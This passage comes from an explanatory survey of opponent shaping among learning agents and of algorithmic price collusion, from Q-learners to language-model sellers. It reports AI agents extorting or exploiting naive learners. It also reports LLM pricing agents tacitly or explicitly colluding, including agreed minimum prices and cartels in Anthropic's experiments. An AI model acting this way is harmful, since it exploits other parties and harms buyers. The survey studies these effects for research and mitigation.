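The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Yet in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 1 each time. Swap regret, a stricter measure, counts this loss because it compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by replacing every play of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with no swap regret, the optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner that has only two actions, or that plays a game in which the payoffs always have the same sum.

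Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the optimiser's best plan in general. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) continue the study of play against such learners.

In the item game, a no-regret learner soon defects almost every time, because regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed. It does so even against tit-for-tat, earning about 1 a round when it could have earned 2. Other agents can neither extort this learner nor cooperate with it. A learner can be led into cooperation only if it judges whole policies by what they earn over many rounds, as the adapting players in Press and Dyson's simulations did.

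### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, known as LOLA, for an agent that expects its opponent to learn. Suppose each agent's policy depends on an adjustable number, θ1 for agent 1 and θ2 for agent 2. A naive learner changes θ1 in the direction that raises V1 while θ2 stays put. A LOLA agent tries to raise

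V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the step that agent 2 is about to take. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, then

Δθ2 = η · ∂V2/∂θ2

For a small step, the LOLA agent's goal is roughly V1 + Δθ2 · ∂V1/∂θ2. Agent 1 can change Δθ2, because its own policy affects which changes pay for agent 2. Differentiating with respect to θ1, and keeping only the influence on agent 2's step, gives the slope that the LOLA agent follows:

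∂V1/∂θ1 + η · (∂V1/∂θ2) · (∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

A naive learner would follow only the part before the plus sign. The part after it has the same form as the indirect effect in the first section's formula. It multiplies agent 2's effect on V1 by a response, which here is the change agent 1 can cause in agent 2's next learning step.

In the one-shot item game, the extra part of a LOLA agent's slope is zero. Agent 2's payoff is V2 = 1 − p2 + 2·p1, so its slope in p2 is −1 whatever p1 is, and the cross-derivative ∂²V2/∂p1∂p2 is zero. Agent 1 can raise or lower agent 2's payoff, but it can't change which action gives agent 2 the higher payoff. A LOLA agent therefore has the same slope as a naive learner, −1, and defects.

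For shaping to work, agent 1 needs a policy that responds to what agent 2 does. Suppose the game repeats, and agent 1 cooperates with probability s after agent 2 has cooperated and never after it has defected. With s = 1 this is tit-for-tat, and with s = 5/7 it is the extorter with a factor of 3. If agent 2 cooperates in a fraction p2 of rounds, agent 1 cooperates in a fraction s·p2, and the average payoffs are

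V1 = 1 + (2 − s)·p2 and V2 = 1 + (2s − 1)·p2

The slope of V1 in s is −p2, so a naive agent 1 keeps lowering s. Once s falls below 1/2, agent 2 earns more by defecting, and the pair ends in mutual defection. But the cross-derivative of V2 is now 2, so a LOLA agent follows the slope

−p2 + 2η·(2 − s)

The outcome depends on η, the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take. If agent 2 is in fact a naive learner and both agents update slowly, they settle as follows.

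| η | s | p2 | Payoff to agent 1 (LOLA) | Payoff to agent 2 (naive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same rule can therefore produce something close to extortion or a fair exchange, though the LOLA agent aims at neither. It raises s when it expects to gain more from agent 2's extra cooperation than it loses by returning favours, and a larger expected step increases the gain it expects from returning them.

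Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with a wider range of policies. Each agent has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The payoffs in their experiment are 3 lower than in the item game, so they are shown in the table with 3 added.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
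| naive | naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA | naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| second-order LOLA | LOLA | 1.83 | 1.86 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners defect, while two LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent plays a naive learner, the LOLA agent gets the larger share of the gains, but the naive learner still does better than it would against another naive learner.

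An owner earns more by choosing LOLA over naive learning, whichever rule the other agent uses. The owner earns 1.72 instead of 1.01 against a naive learner, and 1.96 instead of 1.46 against a LOLA agent. The self-interested choice is therefore also the cooperative one, unlike in the decision whether to adopt a difference reward, where owners faced a prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which expects its opponent to use LOLA, and found that it gained nothing from doing so.

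LOLA agents also almost always learned to play heads and tails with equal probability in matching pennies, while naive learners never settled on a strategy. A LOLA agent can predict that exploiting an opponent's bias now will leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next learning step.

A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid where coins of either colour appear. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. Naive learners took coins of both colours. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's policy parameters, which agents with different owners can seldom do. The figure fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies from their moves.

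### Where the prediction goes wrong

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a game in which this hurts both of them. Two riders on a tandem face opposite ways and push the pedals with forces x and y. Each likes to pedal forwards, but the bike works badly when the forces don't cancel:

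V1 = 2x − (x + y)² and V2 = 2y − (x + y)²

Naive learners stop when x + y = 1. If they started out equal, each ends with a force of 1/2 and a payoff of 0. At that point, a LOLA agent would push harder because it expects the other rider to respond as a naive learner would, by easing off. When both riders are LOLA agents, both push harder and neither eases off, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. In the version of LOLA they analyse, with η = 0.1, each agent ends with a force of 2/3 and a payoff of about −0.44.

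The tandem game also shows that LOLA can push agents away from a fixed point, a pair of policies at which the slope of each agent's reward with respect to its own policy is zero. Naive learners that reach such a point stay there, but LOLA agents leave it because their updates also account for how each agent can influence the other's learning.

An older method called LookAhead avoids this. A LookAhead agent also predicts the other agent's next step, but treats that step as something it can't affect. It preserves the fixed points but doesn't shape the other agent's learning, so it mostly defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. To fix LOLA's problem, Letcher and colleagues proposed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which starts from the LookAhead step and adds some or all of LOLA's shaping term. SOS adds the whole term when the two agree, less when the term would reverse the agent's direction,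 and very little near a fixed point. They prove that SOS agents that start close enough to a stable fixed point converge to it, and in their experiments SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did.

SOS still assumes, mistakenly, that the opponent is a naive learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, show that steps can diverge if an agent instead expects a LOLA opponent, then an opponent that expects a LOLA opponent, and so on. In the tandem game with η = 1, starting from forces of 1/2 each, a naive learner would take a step of 0, a LOLA agent a step of 4, and the next two levels steps of 12 and 28. Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), instead trains two neural networks to propose the agents' steps, and penalises them until each step is the right one given the other.

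Willi and colleagues prove that in the tandem game, agents with consistent predictions can still move away from every stable fixed point. Earlier work had suggested that predicting each other correctly, as COLA agents do, would cure the arrogance. It doesn't, because each agent still chooses its step partly to move the other.

In their experiments, the outcome also depended heavily on η, which the engineer sets. With η = 0.03, every method they tried ended in mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With η = 1, COLA agents cooperated nearly all the time, although their policies were a noisy version of tit-for-tat. In a one-shot ultimatum game over $10, every method led to the unfair split of 8 to 2 when η was low, and only COLA reliably reached the even split when η was high.

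Even the way an agent stores its policy can affect whether it learns to cooperate. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA agents that learned tit-for-tat when their policies were stored as tables of probabilities often learned to defect when neural networks produced the probabilities instead. Two networks with identical behaviour but different weights could take very different learning steps, because LOLA measures the size of a step by the change in the weights, and a small change there can alter behaviour a lot or hardly at all.

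Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead. In its ideal form, two agents that behave alike also learn alike. That form is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it with many small steps, which takes a lot of simulated play. Their agents remembered the whole history of the game and still learned to cooperate with each other while defecting against a partner that always defected. They did nearly as well when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its moves. POLA agents still misjudge each other as LOLA agents do. COLA addresses that problem, but its steps still depend on how the policy is stored.

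### Shaping without a model of the learner

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and others introduced in 2022, does without the formula for the opponent's next learning step. It treats each full run of the ordinary game as one round of a larger game. The other agent learns between runs, and the shaper tries to maximise its total reward over many runs. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the shaper does not need to know how the other agent learns, and it can accept a loss now for an effect that takes many learning steps to appear, whereas LOLA looks only one step ahead. M-FOS agents outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which second-order LOLA had failed to do. LOLA's apparent safety from exploitation therefore held only against opponents that were just as short-sighted.

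Advantage Alignment keeps the ordinary learning procedure and changes the quantity that the agent learns from. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula, which for two agents amounts to

new advantage = own advantage now + w · (the other's advantage now)

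The weight w is proportional to the agent's own advantages so far in the game, with older ones counting for less. The agent favours actions that help the other when w is positive, meaning the game has gone better than average for it, and actions that hurt the other when w is negative. In the item game, if both actions are equally likely, cooperating is 0.5 worse than average for the agent and 1 better than average for its partner, so the agent favours cooperation once w exceeds 1/2. Like tit-for-tat, the rule reciprocates both help and harm, but it also works in games where nobody has labelled the actions as cooperation or defection.

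Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change while investors move money between them. With the default settings, ordinary learners behaved much the same even when investors had a strong incentive to favour green companies, which suggested that the simulation was barely a social dilemma. They created a dilemma by making climate spending 70 times as effective, and Advantage Alignment agents then reached a higher total wealth than ordinary learners. The result shows that the method can handle several agents and continuous choices, but it is weak evidence about real climate policy because the simulation had to be changed so much.

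### How mutual extortion can end in cooperation

Two shapers can end up cooperating, even though a shaper does best against a naive learner by extorting it. Alexander Meulemans and others offered an explanation in 2025, which Weis and colleagues summarise. Agents that meet naive learners learn to extort them, and when two extorters meet, each one's attempt to shape the other pushes the other towards cooperation. A population should therefore contain both naive learners and shapers, because agents need naive learners to escape mutual defection and other shapers to move from extortion to cooperation.

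The item game gives a simple version of the argument. Let both agents cooperate in the opening round. After that, agent 1 returns cooperation with probability s1 and agent 2 with probability s2, and neither cooperates after a defection. Over a long game, agent 1's total gain compared with constant defection is

(1 + 2·s2 − s1) / (1 − s1·s2)

With s1 = s2 = 5/7, two extorters gain only 3.5 each before cooperation dies out. If agent 1 then raises s1 to 1, its own gain rises to 5 and agent 2's to 8. In general, agent 1 gains by raising s1 when s2 is above 1/2 and by lowering it when s2 is below 1/2. So two agents that both start above 1/2 will keep raising their return rates until both play tit-for-tat, while two that start below 1/2 will end up defecting.

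Even the greediest successful extorter has to return more than half of naive learners' favours. An agent that has learned to extort them is therefore already generous enough that it gains reward by becoming more generous towards another extorter.

Earlier experiments on this mechanism put fast naive learners and slow shapers in separate groups. Weis and colleagues gave both roles to the same agents. Each agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of the current game, so it can adapt during the game without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights between games. An agent can therefore be a naive learner within a game and a shaper over many games.

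These agents trained in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game and the item game's payoffs lowered by 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy, which consisted of five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first is a standard method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and shifts the agent towards the actions that did better. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained by either method converged to cooperation with each other.

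Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies, so agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they kept the fixed policies but told each agent at the start who its opponent was. The agent then didn't need to work this out during the game, and it could play one way against fixed policies and another against learners. The fixed policies therefore no longer affected how it played against learners. The second variation is more informative because it prevented cooperation without changing the mix of opponents.

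They then tested the steps of the explanation one at a time:

1. Agents trained only against fixed policies learned to identify the opponent and to reach a best response within the game.
2. Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning the equivalent of about 1.9 a round in the item game with the predictive method and about 2.25 with the standard one.
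3. They trained two such extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games as well as from one game to the next.

The third step was less reliable with the standard method. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later returned to defection. This method's exploiting agent also behaved irregularly, more as if it had found a flaw in its particular victim than learned a general policy of extortion. The evidence for the full chain is therefore strongest for the predictive method, and all of it comes from one game with two small networks.

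### Language models that shape a learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues tried opponent shaping with language models. They used Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters, and had it answer with a single symbol for each move. The naive learner saw only the rules and the previous round, and training updated its weights after every 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome. Its weights changed only after every 100 rounds, so its reward for each update covered five of its opponent's updates. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

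| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The shaper got almost the maximum, while the learner got 0.10, although it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense can't explain this, because an extorted player never does worse than under mutual defection. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating,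 and then reduced it slowly. The learner did not recover, probably because an agent that hardly ever defects gets few chances to learn that defecting brings a higher reward.

The matching pennies result suggests the same weakness. A no-regret learner can't keep losing in a zero-sum game with even odds, but the language model, whose training didn't guarantee no regret, lost nearly every round. Its losses are therefore better evidence of weak learning than of how well a shaper would do against a careful opponent.

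The shaper's advantage did not come from its longer prompt. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within each 20-round run, both still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The advantage also did not depend on an opponent that was unusually cooperative at the start. Learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively.

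In the last two rows of the table, the same method helps both sides. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is the safe choice. Two naive learners settled for hare in nine out of ten runs, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, the researchers doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation to 6. The shaper taught the learner to cooperate and then cooperated itself.

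### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

How a shaper steers a learner depends partly on the shaper's own payoffs. A selfish shaper does best by leading the learner to hunt the stag in the stag hunt, by beating it in matching pennies, and by defecting while the learner cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer could reward the shaper for cooperating, but this can leave the shaper open to exploitation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding it with the sum of both payoffs, the equilibrium became one in which the shaper cooperates and the other agent defects.

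The outcome also depends on whether the victim can shape in return. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a LOLA agent earned 0.26 more per round than its naive partner, but the difference vanished when the partner also used LOLA. Relative speed matters for the same reason. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model shaper kept its weights fixed while its opponent's changed five times. Similarly, the hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations evolved more slowly than the microbes they extorted. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained had no such asymmetry, since each adapted on both a fast and a slow timescale. Garcia Segura and colleagues always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so their results don't show whether two language-model shapers would also come to cooperate.

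Without naive learners, agents may never get above the return rate at which cooperation becomes worthwhile, but an agent that meets mostly naive learners has little reason to go much above it. In the item game, such an agent earns an extra 0.1 a round each time it lowers s by 0.1, as long as s stays above 1/2 and its partners keep cooperating.

A learner can also protect itself by ceasing to learn at the right moment. If it settles on tit-for-tat and stays there, a shaper can no longer change its strategy and earns most by cooperating. This is again Schelling's advantage of commitment, but here the potential victim has it. An agent whose owner keeps training it on its own interactions cannot protect itself this way, and Garcia Segura and colleagues expect that some deployed language models will be trained like this.

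## Bidding and pricing programs, from early automated rules to language models in 2026

Companies put competing programs into real markets long before researchers trained agents to shape each other's learning. The early programs followed fixed rules and did not learn. Each rule made sense for the program's owner, but problems arose from how two such rules interacted.

### Bidding robots in search auctions

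In 2002 and 2003 Overture, a company Yahoo later bought, auctioned the advertising places on search pages. The highest bidder for a keyword got the top place, and an advertiser paid its own bid for each click on its ad. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes programs that bid on advertisers' behalf. The advertiser set the most it would pay for a click. The program then raised the bid a cent at a time until it had the best place available within that limit, and lowered the bid again whenever it could do so without losing that place.

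Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.05. Their bidding programs outbid each other by a cent until the second bids $0.61. The first would lose money by bidding higher, so it drops to $0.05, which still buys second place. The second then lowers its bid to $0.06, which is enough to stay on top, and the two start outbidding each other again. Plotted over time, the bids form a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords in a year of Overture's data.

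Each move in the cycle is a best response to the other program's current bid, but the bids never settle. The advertiser who values the top place most holds it only about half the time. The auctioneer can also earn less than in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In such an auction for a single place, the $0.80 advertiser would always win and pay $0.60 a click. In the cycle, the price averages about $0.33 a click if it spends equal time at each step between $0.05 and $0.60.

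Overture's actual losses were smaller. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what it would have earned from an auction that charges each advertiser for what its presence costs the others. In a single auction of this kind, an advertiser does best to bid its true value and has no reason to track its rivals. They estimated that revenue from popular keywords would have been at least 7% higher. Averaged over all keywords, including those with few bidders, the estimate was a third below actual revenue. The estimate is a lower bound because they inferred each advertiser's value from its highest bid of the week.

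By 2005 Google and Yahoo both used something closer to a second-price auction, but advertisers still seemed to react to one another. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords about every seven minutes and found that the median time an advertiser held the top position was 14 minutes on both search engines.

### A book for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Two sellers on Amazon offered new copies, each for more than a million dollars. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching the page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

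A full round therefore multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429

which is a rise of 26.8%. The prices that Eisen recorded fit this well. At first profnath asked $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook at $2,198,177. Two more rounds give $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds after that give about $23,698,690, less than $40 above the peak. Then somebody noticed, and the prices fell to $106.23 and $134.97. The same rules would have passed the old peak again 51 rounds later.

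If one seller sets its price at a times the other's, and the other sets its price at b times the first one's, n rounds multiply the price by (ab)ⁿ. The price grows without limit if ab is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if ab is less than 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have fallen by about 0.3% a round.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed to charge more than profnath. An engineer who tested bordeebook's rule against a fixed price would have seen an ordinary 27% markup.

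### Competitive and monopoly prices

The booksellers reached a price that nobody would pay. Sellers gain far more from a high price that still attracts buyers, provided they don't undercut each other. Economists usually study this problem with Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers set prices at the same time and buyers then choose. If the products are identical, everybody buys from the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by undercutting the other by a cent until the price is close to cost. If the products differ, a seller who charges more keeps some customers, so the competitive price stays somewhat above cost.

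The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the products would charge. Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

Many of the experiments with pricing programs use the market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each unit costs 1 to make, and a seller that charges p_i sells

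q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j)/0.25))

where the sum runs over all sellers and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Its profit is (p_i − 1)·q_i. With two sellers this gives the following payoffs.

| Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.925 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
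| Seller 1 undercuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The last row shows the most profitable undercut, which raises seller 1's profit by 0.074 until seller 2 reacts. If seller 2 responds by charging the competitive price forever, the grim trigger formula gives a patience threshold of (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Sellers that expect retaliation therefore need only modest patience to keep the monopoly price.

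### Q-learners that keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether programs would discover such retaliation without any instruction to collude. They used Q-learners whose state s was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states, so each program's table had 3,375 entries. After charging price a in state s, the program updated one of them:

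Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(profit + δ·highest Q in the next state)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The programs at first chose prices at random, then explored less and less. Training ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues express the result as a profit gain, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It dropped to 16% when they lowered δ to 0.35, which made later profits count for little, and it was also low for programs without memory. The coarse price list alone could produce a gain of up to 12%, so the programs with low δ or no memory priced almost competitively.

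To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of pricing programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for a single period while the other continued with what it had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it.

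After a small forced price cut, both programs' prices fell further before they recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They considered the further fall natural for a punishment, but hard to explain if the programs were simply drifting back to a resting point.

### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effect on margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices, most of which fell around the time the software came out. Stations that adopted it may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

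Stations without a local competitor did not earn higher margins after adoption. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In an earlier working paper by Assad, margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted and did not change where only one did.

If the software only judged demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitor. The pattern therefore suggests that the programs affected one another. It can't show how, because margins can be high whether sellers retaliate against price cuts or never discover that a cut would be profitable.

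### High prices from failed learning

With mid-range settings, training Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average. For a shop that changes prices every 15 minutes, that would be 24 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open problem. Both sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings.

A more basic objection is that the programs may charge high prices because they have learned badly. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak studied Q-learners in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. The Q-learners restricted output more without memory than with it, even though without memory they could not punish anyone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if it rests on reward and punishment, and "spurious" if high prices persist because the programs fail to find a profitable undercut.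 It proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck charging high prices of the spurious kind. Like the Q-learners that kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a program can keep an outdated, low estimate of what undercutting would earn because it has stopped trying it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the two explanations on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market. The pairs settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and reacted to a forced price cut in the way Calvano and colleagues had reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped all learning and ran further tests.

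- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program cut its price, much as it did after an undercut.
- They enumerated where each pair would go from every possible pair of prices. In 914 pairs all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle, so the pair would return after any disturbance. Pairs with random tables also returned in 70% of trials, though more slowly.
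- They paired the programs with an opponent that used grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good.
- They matched programs from different training runs. Prices fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%.

The result of the forced price increase is not decisive, because a rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price could also react to a price rise. The calculation of what a seller could gain is stronger counterevidence. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best possible plan against each partner, it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. A seller following that plan can choose each later price to suit the partner's reaction, instead of returning to its learned rule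 after one cut and taking the full punishment.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes from the usual prices. Training time also explains part of the gap. When they trained five pairs to the point where Calvano and colleagues' rule would stop training, the best plan gained 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

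Prices also fell when the programs had more possible prices, from 64% of the way to monopoly with 15 prices to 23% with 200. But the longer list makes learning much harder. A table for 200 prices has 8 million entries, four times the number of training steps, so training must have left most entries unchanged.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the learned policies do contain punishments, and proposes detecting and removing them. It bases this view on Calvano and colleagues' experiment and adds no separate evidence. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, removing punishments might leave prices high. Pairing each program with a new partner would lower prices, but only until the new pair learned to charge more. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85%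 to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

### Language models as sellers

Language models largely remove the objection about training time, because a seller can use one without training it for the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It did not have the demand formula and could not send messages to the other agent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

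Fish and colleagues ran simulations of 300 periods each with two versions of the instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

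The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then charged significantly more. They also found that agents tended to follow a rival's price increases and cuts. That would fit reward and punishment, but the booksellers on Amazon also followed each other's prices without punishing anything. The experiment with replaced notes is better evidence because it changed the agent's stated concern while leaving the market as it was.

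Garra got weaker results with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment with larger groups. Three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit, sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of rival vending businesses, have also formed cartels.

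When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but the evidence is weaker than for the agreed price floors, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price in a competitive market.

### Rivals with other goals, information or models

Two firms seldom run the same model with the same instructions and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and made each one patient or short-sighted by setting the time horizon in its instructions.

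| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that still learns | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
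| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut, and it can't be relied on to punish undercutting later. A seller that sees less of its rival's price history may not notice an undercut. Three agents raised prices further than two, but took much longer to coordinate. Extra sellers also lower the competitive price from which these percentages are measured. The runs with Q-learners lasted at most 1,000 periods, which is very short for a Q-learner, so they are weak evidence of what the pair might eventually learn.

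A difference in model size didn't reduce prices; the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied leaders and followers in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. In Calvano and colleagues' market, moving from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. If one seller undercuts to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each of the others' profits falls to 0.08. The patience threshold for grim trigger rises from 0.39 with two sellers to about 0.56 with four.

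When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents achieved 79% of the possible profit gain, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24%, and GPT agents none. The GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed prices down.

Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets with Gemini agents, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and markets with Claude agents were less so. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop prices from settling.

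In mixed markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini raised prices most but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged a few cents less. Under the demand formula, if one seller charges 2.05 and the other three charge 2.00, the higher-priced seller earns 0.178 and each of the others earns 0.208. The higher-priced seller would earn 0.200 by matching the others' price. Yet once a market had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it.

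In these two studies, whether variety among sellers protected buyers depended on the kind of variety. The differences that lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' study were in sellers' goals, information or learning methods. Lee's agents had the same goal and information and differed only in the underlying model. That kind of variety did not help buyers much in either study.

### What a seller sees before it sets a price

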